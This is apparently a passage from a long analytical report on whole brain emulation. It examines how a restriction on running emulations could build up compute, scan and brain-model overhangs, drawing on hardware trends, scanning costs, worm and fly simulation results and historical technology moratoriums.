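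All of these rates measure calculations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, but according to the memo, an emulation would run out of memory before it ran out of speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years, while their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If both trends continued for ten years, a new chip would be about 130 times as fast as today's but have only eight times the memory. Memory per H100-equivalent would therefore fall by a factor of 16, and the number of emulations in the example would fall from 640 to 40.

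That is probably too pessimistic. Chip makers have been choosing how much memory to include with AI customers in mind, and programmers can often use spare processing speed to compress stored data. Still, the doubling time in the formula should be the one for the resource that limits emulations, and forecasts of H100-equivalents don't provide it.

### Price, stock and better software

The price of computing can rise even as the installed stock grows. In 2026 the stock of chips was on course to at least double, yet by May demand had raised the rent for an hour of GPU time by about 30%. If that increase applied to the memo's rate of $2 an hour, an emulation would cost $52,000 an hour instead of $40,000, and a million dollars would run it for 19 hours instead of 25. So more emulations could have run at the end of the year than at the beginning, but each would have cost more.

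Sandberg's overshoot, which reached the billions in some of his scenarios, assumes that the chips are already available to buy. If they are not, the population can grow only as fast as people can make chips, build data centres and connect the power. Emulation could therefore be very cheap when a restriction ends and still start fairly slowly. If chips were plentiful but emulation was still expensive, there would be enough hardware to start a large population at once, but few people could afford an emulation.

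The price of memory may not fall very fast either. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of a data-centre chip doubled about every five years. This cancels more than half of the growth in memory per chip, so memory per dollar doubles only about every ten years. The extended version of Sandberg's model assumed much faster progress, with the cost of each emulation falling tenfold every 6.4 years.

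Better software works like extra chips. If programmers reduce the computing that an emulation needs by a factor *E* during the delay, the formula becomes

*N*(*D*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*D*/*d*) × *E*

A tenfold cut in the computing power each emulation needs would turn the 640 emulations into 6,400. Hardware that doubles in capacity every two years would take more than six years to produce the same increase. A cut this large is quite possible, since by the memo's figures, switching from constant to event-driven updates reduces the computation at least tenfold. AI companies have also made large efficiency gains. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

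But AI companies have thousands of engineers working on efficiency, and they can measure every improvement on models that are already running. Zanichelli and colleagues note that neuroscientists began to use GPUs widely only recently and that most of their tools still lack event-driven methods. Under a restriction, few people would have a reason to make emulations more efficient.

Engineers might reduce the computing power needed by distillation, which means training a much smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. This could hardly be done during a restriction, because producing the training data would require running the emulation, perhaps for years of its subjective time. If distillation works, the number of emulations could therefore jump once when the restriction ends and again when the distilled versions are ready. However, a distilled copy may not count as an emulation, since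 it might match the original's behaviour through different internal processes.

### Two population curves

Suppose again that 20 emulations can run at first and that capacity doubles every two years.

| Years since emulation became possible | Running without a restriction | Running with a ten-year restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 160 | 0 |
| 8 | 320 | 0 |
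| 10 | 640 | 640 |
| 12 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

As in the earlier doubling example, the second world misses only the gradual increase, which here is eight years with fewer than 320 emulations running.

In the first world, emulations live through about 1,800 emulation-years in the first ten years, and the restriction prevents all of that experience. Once the restriction ends, 640 emulations whose number keeps doubling every two years will live through another 1,800 in just under two years. For any steady doubling time, however long the restriction lasts, it prevents no more experience than the released population will have in its first doubling period.

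The climb is valuable mainly because some problems take time to appear. The memo's author thinks the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are the hardest part of a brain model to get right, and that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then drift, much as a person changes under long-term medication. Suppose such a fault causes serious distress, but only after an emulation has run for five years. In the first world, the oldest emulations begin to suffer from it when 113 emulations are running. In the second world, nobody can find the fault until five years after the restriction ends, when 3,620 are running.

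Faster computers do not help much with that. An emulation running at five times human speed would reveal in one year a fault that takes five subjective years to appear, but somebody would have to run it for that year before starting the rest, and operators in the second world would not be required to wait. For other faults, the number of emulations matters more than how long they run. If a defect affects one emulation in 500, it would probably not appear in the first world until around the tenth year, while running 640 emulations would reveal it almost immediately in either world.

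The two curves may not meet exactly. Without a restriction, companies might have built extra data centres to run emulations for paying customers, so the first world could have more emulations in year ten. The first curve might also start more slowly than the table suggests, because early operators would study one or two emulations before filling every available chip. The jump in the second column assumes that somebody wants to run 640 emulations on the day the restriction ends and can get the chips.

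### Would anyone use the chips?

An overhang of computing power would consist of chips already in use, so an operator would have to outbid a current user to start an emulation. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, models for video and biology, and other uses. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

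A company with enough money can get large blocks of chips quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which had grown to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. The first site alone would hold 15 emulations. So competition for chips would make starting emulations expensive, but would not necessarily delay it.

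Electricity is harder to reassign because it limits everything chips do. The figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* imply about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. One emulation would use about 27 megawatts, over a million times the roughly 20 watts a living brain uses. The 640 emulations in the example would need 17 gigawatts, more than three times New York City's average use, and the 20,480 would need about 550 gigawatts, more than the whole United States uses. Chips will become more efficient, but if the trends Del Sozzo and colleagues found continue, memory per watt would improve only about fivefold in ten years. A very large population would have to wait for new power stations unless the AI industry had already built them for its own use.

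The memo's strongest argument against a population boom is about cost. A senior professional earns about $200 an hour. An hour of emulation costs $40,000 and yields one to five hours of human thought, depending on the speed, so each hour of thought costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the professional's rate. If computing became 30% better value every year and human wages stayed the same, an emulation would take 14 to 20 years to match a human professional on price, and longer if memory improved more slowly.

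AI systems are cheaper still. One can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated writer would take several hours and cost perhaps a million times more. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would also make AI systems cheaper. Only better emulation software could close it, and the memo's author doubts that it ever will, because brains did not evolve to run efficiently on GPUs.

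Hanson's scenario of billions of copies assumed that AI would remain very hard to build, which no longer looks plausible. If AI can already do the work when emulation arrives, most of the economic reason to run millions of copies disappears, however many chips are available. In that case, only a few hundred emulations might start when a restriction ends, even if the hardware could run many thousands.

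But some people would want emulations for reasons other than cheap labour. Someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation can't substitute a language model, and neither can a family that wants a particular person back. Neuroscientists want to watch a working brain under controlled conditions, and drug developers want to test treatments on one. Some philosophers believe that more happy lives make the world better, and a rich donor who agreed might pay for emulations for their own sake. Emulations might also want copies of themselves and earn or raise the money to run them.

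If each emulation cost $350 million a year to run, the population would not be very large at first. A government programme with $10 billion a year could run 28. The number would grow as the price fell, but the only people emulated as a way to survive would be those willing to undergo a scan that destroys the brain.

Emulating animals would be much cheaper than emulating humans. Schons's figure for a mouse with the simplest kind of model neuron is 20 GPUs, which would cost $40 an hour. At 20 GPUs each, 20,000 mice could run on the 1% of chips that could run 20 humans. A drug company could afford hundreds of them. If a restriction covered animals as well as humans, the biggest jump when it ended might well be in emulated laboratory mice, because AI systems are a poor substitute for them and mice have no say in how many copies people make.

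Estimates for other kinds of digital population also suggest that demand will matter more than hardware. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimated the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they feel anything. He made one estimate from how people might use these systems and another from the supply of chips. He concluded that hundreds of millions could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit. In his median case, most are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many humans want one. Very large populations come from unlikely scenarios in which the systems replace office workers or take part in simulations. But each system needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that an emulation does, so hardware may still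 limit the number of emulations even if there are enough chips for these systems.

### Forecasts of rapid growth

The most direct forecasts of how fast a digital population might grow come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The paper defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents estimated how many years after the creation of the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

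| Welfare capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. One reason participants gave for fast growth was a compute overhang, including chips that companies could switch from training to running digital minds. Others cited limited energy and capital, weak demand and possible government limits as reasons for slower growth.

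Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Emulations would probably come later, and one participant noted that brain simulations may face more barriers to rapid growth. Another pointed out that the assumption makes high numbers more likely. If someone creates a digital mind that soon, digital minds are presumably easy to make or a side effect of ordinary AI progress, so more would quickly follow. The sample probably also overrepresented people who already considered digital minds likely or important.

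Emulations would need far more hardware than machine-learning minds. One participant assumed that a digital mind would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so on paper 40 million H100-equivalents could run about 79 million such minds. The same chips could run only 2,000 emulations. Reaching the survey's first threshold of a thousand humans with emulations would take half of all the AI chips in the world, and reaching a million would take 500 times the entire stock. Emulations could not grow at the survey's median rate unless they came to need thousands of times less computing power. If machine-learning minds did grow at that rate, emulations would also have to compete with them for chips.

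## What happens to scans and brain models while runs are held back

An operator can emulate only brains that somebody has scanned and that researchers know how to model, however many chips are free when a restriction ends. Chips would keep improving during a restriction, but human scans might not accumulate, given their cost, and brain models might not improve if nobody could test them.

### What it takes to scan a human brain

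The human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres in volume, roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. A group with six automated electron microscopes took six months to image one cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated how long different microscopes would take to image a whole human brain. The last column uses their figures to show the cost of a ten-year project, counting only the price of the microscopes.

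| Method | Microscope-years per human brain | Price of one microscope | Microscopes for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated electron microscope | 3.6 million | $250,000 | 360,000, costing $90 billion |
| Faster electron microscope that steers its beam | 333,000 | $500,000 | 33,300, costing $17 billion |
| Light microscope, tissue expanded 24-fold | 373,000 | $104,000 | 37,300, costing $3.9 billion |
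| Finer light microscope, tissue expanded 4.5-fold | 11,400 | $300,000 | 1,140, costing $340 million |

The second row is close to the figure Zanichelli and colleagues cite, 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Cutting the tissue is slow too. By Collins and colleagues' figures, 200 automatic slicing machines would need more than 11 years to slice one human brain.

The last two rows are hypothetical, because they combine one laboratory's microscope with another's way of expanding tissue. In the fastest method, the microscope images the top layer of the swollen gel, ultraviolet light dissolves that layer, and the microscope moves on to the next. Its developers tried it on part of a mouse brain expanded only twofold, which was enough to follow axons but not to reconstruct every dendrite and synapse. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. Technicians would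 have to cut it into blocks, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this without losing tissue at the cuts. Collins and colleagues think expansion microscopy might produce a human connectome in 25 to 50 years, and that electron microscopy will not for a very long time.

Tracing the neurons also costs money. Schons puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and each later one at tens of billions, since the microscopes would already exist. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption that software will take over the proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, attributed more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome made by electron microscopy to human proofreaders. A Google tracing tool called PATHFINDER has since cut their work about 80-fold. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the total cost per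 neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion.

### How scans build up

Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, whereas a scan lasts for as long as somebody keeps copies of it.

Only the raw images are expensive to store. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would fill 206 million terabytes, or $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. The best compression method they found shrinks such images up to 128-fold, which would cut the cost to about $18 million. The state of a finished emulation would take up about 3,500 terabytes and fit on disks costing less than $40,000. Custodians might keep only the finished emulation to save money, but a later brain model might need features that are visible in the raw images and missing from the wiring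 diagram.

Raw images also become more useful as tracing software improves. Schons reports that laboratories have imaged large pieces of brain from ten more organisms without proofreading the data, so modellers generally can't use it. If tracing became automatic during a restriction, a backlog like this could quickly become usable wiring diagrams.

Biologists have reasons to scan brains even if nobody may run emulations of them. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind a 2024 fly connectome, now wants to offer the same kind of microscopy to researchers across biology. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. Work like this would improve scanning during a restriction, but it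 doesn't require scanning whole human brains.

Most of the stored scans would therefore be of small animals. Schons expects that, once software does the proofreading, an additional fly connectome will cost a few hundred thousand dollars and an additional mouse connectome tens of millions. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year for ten years, and a connectome costs $300,000 for a fly, $30 million for a mouse and $30 billion for a human. The billion dollars would buy about 3,300 fly connectomes, 33 mouse connectomes or a thirtieth of one human connectome. A large overhang of human scans would need either a huge fall in cost or investors willing to pay tens of billions of dollars for a scan they might not be allowed to use for decades.

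### Do preserved brains count?

People who hope to live again as emulations could have their brains preserved without paying for a scan. Chemically fixed tissue can be stored and scanned later, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among the advantages of mapping dead brains over recording living ones. During a restriction, a thousand people might choose preservation even if no human brains were scanned.

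These brains are not yet part of the scan overhang, because they must be scanned before an operator can run them. If the world's microscopes could scan two brains a year when the restriction ended, a thousand preserved brains would add two new individuals in the first year, just as twenty would. Preserved brains would matter more if scanning became cheap, or if the restriction covered scanning as well as running. Under that broader restriction, people would store brains instead of scans, and the later release of emulations would be slower because each brain would still have to be scanned.

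Storing a preserved brain also has an advantage over scanning it now, because scanning destroys the brain and researchers have to decide beforehand what to record. If they wait, they can choose the scanning method after they learn what an emulation needs, provided the preservation process has kept the relevant molecules in place.

### What researchers learn from a run

Nobody can record the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Modellers will have to work out how most neurons behave from their shape and chemistry. The only animals in which they can check such inferences thoroughly are small ones, using a procedure like this:

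1. Record as many neurons as possible in a living animal. Switch some of them on or off with light to see which others respond.
2. Scan the same animal's brain after death.
3. Build a model whose neurons and synapses take their properties from the scan.
4. Run the model, and compare its activity and behaviour with recordings that the modellers have not used to build it.
5. Where they differ, look for what the scan or the model left out, and collect that information from the next animal.

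The first two steps are already hard. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scan the same fish. A strict run restriction would allow this work but forbid the fourth step, which they would need to tell whether they had recorded the right things.

Models of parts of brains suggest what a run can reveal. The Allen Institute built a model of a small column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons. Its developers ran it to make several predictions about how this part of the brain is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of them. Another group later found that electrical currents in the model did not match those in living mice, and improved the match by adjusting the strength of connections and adding feedback from other areas. They could not have found this mismatch by studying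 a stored wiring diagram.

A restriction on whole-brain runs might still permit models of this size. Researchers could also learn a good deal from living animals. In flies, only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons are in contact, so researchers measuring how strongly neurons affect one another could ignore nearly all pairs. Brain models would therefore continue to improve, though more slowly. Faults that appear only when a whole brain learns, sleeps or controls a body would stay hidden. The field could also shrink, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

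Meanwhile, laboratories might accumulate scans that nobody can ever use. Deng told the McGovern Institute that, besides the wiring, an emulation needs the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. Electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy can label about 20 proteins, but Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels. Researchers cannot record an animal's activity after it has died. Some of these scans might become usable if researchers learned to predict the missing chemistry from the shape of a synapse, but otherwise no amount of computing power would make them usable.

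### Which animals the restriction covers

How far the brain model gets depends on which animals researchers may still run.

| Runs that the restriction forbids | What researchers can still test | Likely position when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| All animals | Single neurons and pieces of brain | Many chips, no working brain model, scans of doubtful value |
| Mammals | Whole worms, fish and flies | Methods that work in small animals but that nobody has tested in a whole mammal |
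| Humans | Whole mice and perhaps monkeys | A working mammal model, and human runs soon afterwards if a usable human scan exists |

If the restriction covers all animals, researchers will first have to do the small-animal work it held back, so lifting it will not immediately produce a population of human emulations. Schons's optimistic timetable puts about 15 to 20 years between a good emulation of a fly-sized brain and the first human one. The compute overhang might be even larger by then, but people would see emulated fish and mice first and have some time to learn from them.

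The overhang argument applies best to a restriction on human runs alone. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that success with a mouse would trigger massive investment in human emulation. If investors thought the restriction would end, some of that money could go into human scans while it was still in force. Operators could then start human emulations almost as soon as it ended. But they would be using a brain model that had already worked in other mammals, so the emulations would be less likely to suffer from a basic error in it.

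There is also a welfare argument for running small animals first. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes simulating a brain's development from the embryo instead of scanning an adult. It recommends starting with creatures such as roundworms and moving up gradually, to check that the simulated beings are not suffering in unnatural ways. A restriction on all runs would prevent that check, but it would also prevent any suffering the small animals might experience. Whether it is better than allowing small-animal runs depends partly on how likely an emulated worm or fish is to feel anything.

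### One brain model, many scans

A brain model would take many years of research, but researchers might have to do most of that work only once for each species. This is because individual mice differ much less in how their ion channels open or how a given type of synapse strengthens than in their wiring. If a model worked for several mice, researchers could probably apply it to a new mouse by loading the new scan and adjusting a few settings.

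An experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe gives this some support. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice would respond to films. For new mice, they kept the core of the network fixed and retrained only the parts that handled each animal's inputs and outputs. This gave more accurate predictions than training a separate network for every mouse. Because the network imitates activity without copying the brain's wiring, the experiment shows that mouse brains respond in similar ways, but not that one set of biological rules fits them all.

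If one brain model does fit many individuals, the scan overhang could appear suddenly. A laboratory with fifty mouse scans but no working model, for example, has an overhang of zero because none of the scans is usable. The overhang could rise to fifty on the day somebody finds the right model, which could happen during a restriction or years after it ends.

Some of the fifty would probably fail. The model might need a protein that the laboratory labelled in only half of them, or it might work for young mice but not old ones. Human scans could be harder still, because people vary in genes that affect how they respond to drugs, stress and lack of sleep, and these differences might change the rules as well as the wiring. Scans made the same way as the test animals' scans would have the best chance.

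Sandberg suggested that good scanning methods would probably speed up neuroscience and that better neuroscience would improve scanning. A stock of scans could therefore help researchers complete the brain model sooner even if nobody ran any of them, since researchers could compare the wiring of many individuals. But if a restriction on runs slowed neuroscience, scanning could also improve more slowly.

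### Few source brains or many

With many chips and very few scans, most emulations would be copies of the same people. Speaking to Gizmodo, Hanson imagined copying a good lawyer a billion times. Eckersley and Sandberg's reason for scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them was that it would increase the initial population of emulations, though they thought this depended on the scenario.

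This is easier to reconcile with their argument that a gradual start is safer if the extra scans change who the emulations are, while chips limit how many can run. If the chips can run 640 emulations, an operator with one scan can start 640 copies of one person, and an operator with ten scans can start 64 copies of each. The second population would contain a wider range of values and abilities, and no single person's faults or ambitions would dominate it.

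Using more source brains would make it much less likely that all the emulations suffer, but it would not necessarily reduce the expected number that do. Suppose every scan has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that causes distress. If all 640 emulations come from one source brain, there is a 90% chance that none suffers and a 10% chance that all do. If each comes from a different brain, about 64 will almost certainly suffer. The expected number is 64 in both cases.

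The operator with one scan could improve on these odds by running one copy for a year, asking it how it felt, and starting the other 639 only if all was well. Testing 640 different people this way would take 640 times as much computing. A scan overhang therefore makes the first population more varied but harder to check in advance. The overhang would help most if operators added new people slowly, and do the most harm if they started every stored scan at once.

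If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, they could all be copies of one composite person, no matter how many partial scans were used to make it. Greater variety would come only with complete scans of individuals. At tens of billions of dollars each, ten complete scans would cost several hundred billion.

### Consent and custody

When one person is the source of thousands of emulations, the choice of that person matters a great deal. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed accepting only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and looking for people with a lasting sense of well-being and benevolent values. They would exclude project staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer, and train candidates for a long period so that anyone with doubts could withdraw.

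A run restriction would make it much harder for a donor to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues point out that donors to the Human Genome Project could not remove their DNA sequences from its public database. Someone whose brain is destructively scanned has even less control, because by then they are dead. Suppose a woman agrees in 2040 to one emulation for medical research, and the restriction ends in 2065. By then a different company may own the scan and want a thousand copies for work that did not exist when she signed. Her relatives could guess at her wishes, but only her emulation could say whether she still agreed, and someone would have to run it to ask.

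Human donors, unlike mice, could deal with some of this in advance by limiting the number of copies and the permitted uses, and by setting a date by which the custodian must delete the scan. Deleting a stored scan would cause no suffering, but a donor who hoped to survive as an emulation would lose that chance, so she might prefer a consent form with no expiry date.

The longer a scan sits in storage, the more chances thieves have to copy it. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft over 25 years would be about 40%, and the owner might never notice because the original would still be there. The raw images are fairly safe because they are so large. Sending 206 million terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 520 years, and 128-fold compression would reduce that to about four years. Sending the finished state of an emulation would take just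 over three days.

Someone who stole a scan would still need a brain model and thousands of chips to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if others could easily steal it. They tentatively favoured open research and free software, assuming that people could secure the computers that run emulations. Publishing a brain model would let many groups check it for mistakes, but it would also give anyone with a stolen scan most of what they needed to run the scan in a country that doesn't restrict runs.

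## Evidence from worm and fly models and from paused technologies

The overhang argument makes two predictions testable before human emulation exists. The first is that if every ingredient but one is ready, progress should jump when the last one arrives. Work on worms and flies provides some evidence about this. The second is that if a technology is deliberately held back while the things it depends on improve, it should advance unusually fast once the restriction ends. Past bans and moratoriums provide some evidence about that.

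### Forty years with the worm's wiring

For decades, computers have been powerful enough to simulate 300 simple neurons, and researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but they lacked a model of its brain. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of that gap by using light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 living worms and recording which other neurons responded. The measurements cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head.

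They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, setting each connection's strength from synapse counts and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. The simulation matched the measurements so poorly that assuming an average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Next they fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the wiring diagram. The match improved but remained poor.

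This is partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly.

Recent models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour and neural activity. BAAIWorm combines detailed neurons with a simulated body, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement and compares their simulated responses with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, conclude that after years of failure, researchers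 have only recently begun to simulate the worm's whole brain, imperfectly and for a few behaviours.

The worm is a clear case of computing power accumulating for decades without causing a jump. But it is weak evidence about what would happen after someone found a good brain model, because nobody has found one yet.

### How quickly fly models followed the maps

For simple simulations of the fly, the missing ingredient was the wiring. Once researchers had it, whole-brain models followed almost immediately.

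| Map | Journal publication | Simulation of the mapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Female fly's brain | October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Female fly's brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | October 2026 |

These gaps were a little longer than they look, because modellers often get a map before a journal publishes it. For example, the June 2026 map had already circulated as a preprint when The Transmitter reported on it in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

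The first model in the table comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The team had posted a version in May 2023, before the map was finished. The model has 127,400 simple threshold neurons. Nearly all its settings came from earlier research, and the modellers had to choose only one number, the strength of a synapse's effect on the next neuron.

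When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the proboscis extend, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four made the proboscis extend.

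The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because one experiment tested whether 106 types of neuron move the proboscis, and most do not. Predicting "no movement" for all 106 would have been right about 87% of the time. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a companion study used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

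Many of the fly model's mistakes have causes similar to those of the worm model's. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron has no baseline activity to suppress. The model also leaves out electrical connections and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave.

Running a fly model takes very little money or hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits the male fly's 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. *The cyborg fly* (2026) has one author, who had no specific funding and used connectomes and code that other teams had released. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a team of five at the company Eon Systems built a virtual fly mainly from published parts, connecting Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing vision model and an existing simulated body. A few of the brain model's output neurons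 control turning, speed, grooming and feeding, while separately trained controllers move the legs. The team calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

### What the fly models still lack

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They kept Shiu and colleagues' settings and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Of 15 pathways with known functions, seven passed. One failure was the last step of the escape jump, which in a living fly depends partly on an electrical connection missing from the map. When the researchers added a substitute by hand, the signal got through. Some steering neurons had the right effect only when the rest of the network was already active.

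They then put the network in a simulated body and had it search for the sources of smells behind walls. It reached 95% of them. A network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners reached 18%. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* had asked for this sort of comparison, since a trained interface can make a body walk whatever network it is connected to. Minnick and colleagues' interface had no trained parts, so the fly's wiring did make a difference.

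However, the 95% figure overstates the wiring's contribution. A hand-written rule determined the smell's direction and turned the body, while the network determined how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. When the researchers replaced the network's output with a fixed number, even the shuffled network found an average of 2.55 of three sources in one arena.

The most useful result may be a fault in how the model learned. Minnick and colleagues trained it to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. The model learned to avoid the smell, but it did so just as well when the punishment came without any smell. About two thirds of the simulated cells that identify smells stayed active with no smell present, whereas in a living fly only 5 to 10% respond to any one smell. After the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original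 strength, the model learned only when smell and punishment came together. A strict restriction on running models would prevent modellers from finding faults like this.

The fly evidence therefore supports the first prediction for simulations but not yet for emulations. The software and computers were already available when the map arrived, so researchers could build useful models very quickly. But those models showed that other ingredients were still missing. If a run restriction ended while several ingredients were still missing, progress would probably come in a series of smaller steps.

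Cheap computing has not led people to simulate large numbers of flies either. Minnick and colleagues ran 20 flies through nine arenas with each of three versions of the wiring, for a total of 540 runs. The 20 had the same brain and differed only in their starting conditions and random input. The researchers could presumably have run many more, but they needed only enough for their statistics. Human emulations might attract more demand, for the reasons given earlier, but the flies are an example of a large compute overhang that people mostly leave unused.

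### Looking for catch-up in other technologies

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) is the main search for past overhangs. It examines several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, looking for steady progress, then a pause, then fast growth back to the old trend. This pattern counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and the later growth came from inputs that had improved during it. The survey also considers technologies that a government banned and later allowed again.

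He answered that there were no good examples, and that the closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed.

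Optical cables fit the graph expected from an overhang better, but their pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. This resembles the wait for a brain model, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a ban.

Prohibition is closer to a run restriction because it stopped people from legally using something they already knew how to make. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol. Yet Americans drank less after the ban than before. AI Impacts found no good price data, so alcohol may have become cheaper to make without people wanting more of it.

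People do not expect an overhang in nuclear power. Its costs were falling in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules became stricter. Supporters of looser rules hope construction costs will fall roughly tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They do not predict a sudden drop to the level that 60 more years of the old trend would have reached.

In the discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader suggested the growth of navies after the limits of the interwar years as another possible example. The reply was that the US Navy might show something similar but the other great powers' navies did not, and that the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation.

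AI Impacts' result is good evidence that catch-up is not automatic, but weaker evidence that it is rare after a ban ends. Few of the graphs include a ban that a government later lifted completely, so there were few chances to see what happens afterwards. Most of the graphs also show a technology's cost, output or best performance, whereas a sudden start of emulations would be a jump in the number of emulated people running, possibly without any recent improvement in the technology.

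### Two research moratoriums

Biologists have twice paused a line of research because of its possible dangers. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause was voluntary and mainly concerned genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance and tumour viruses, though AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, while some experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976.

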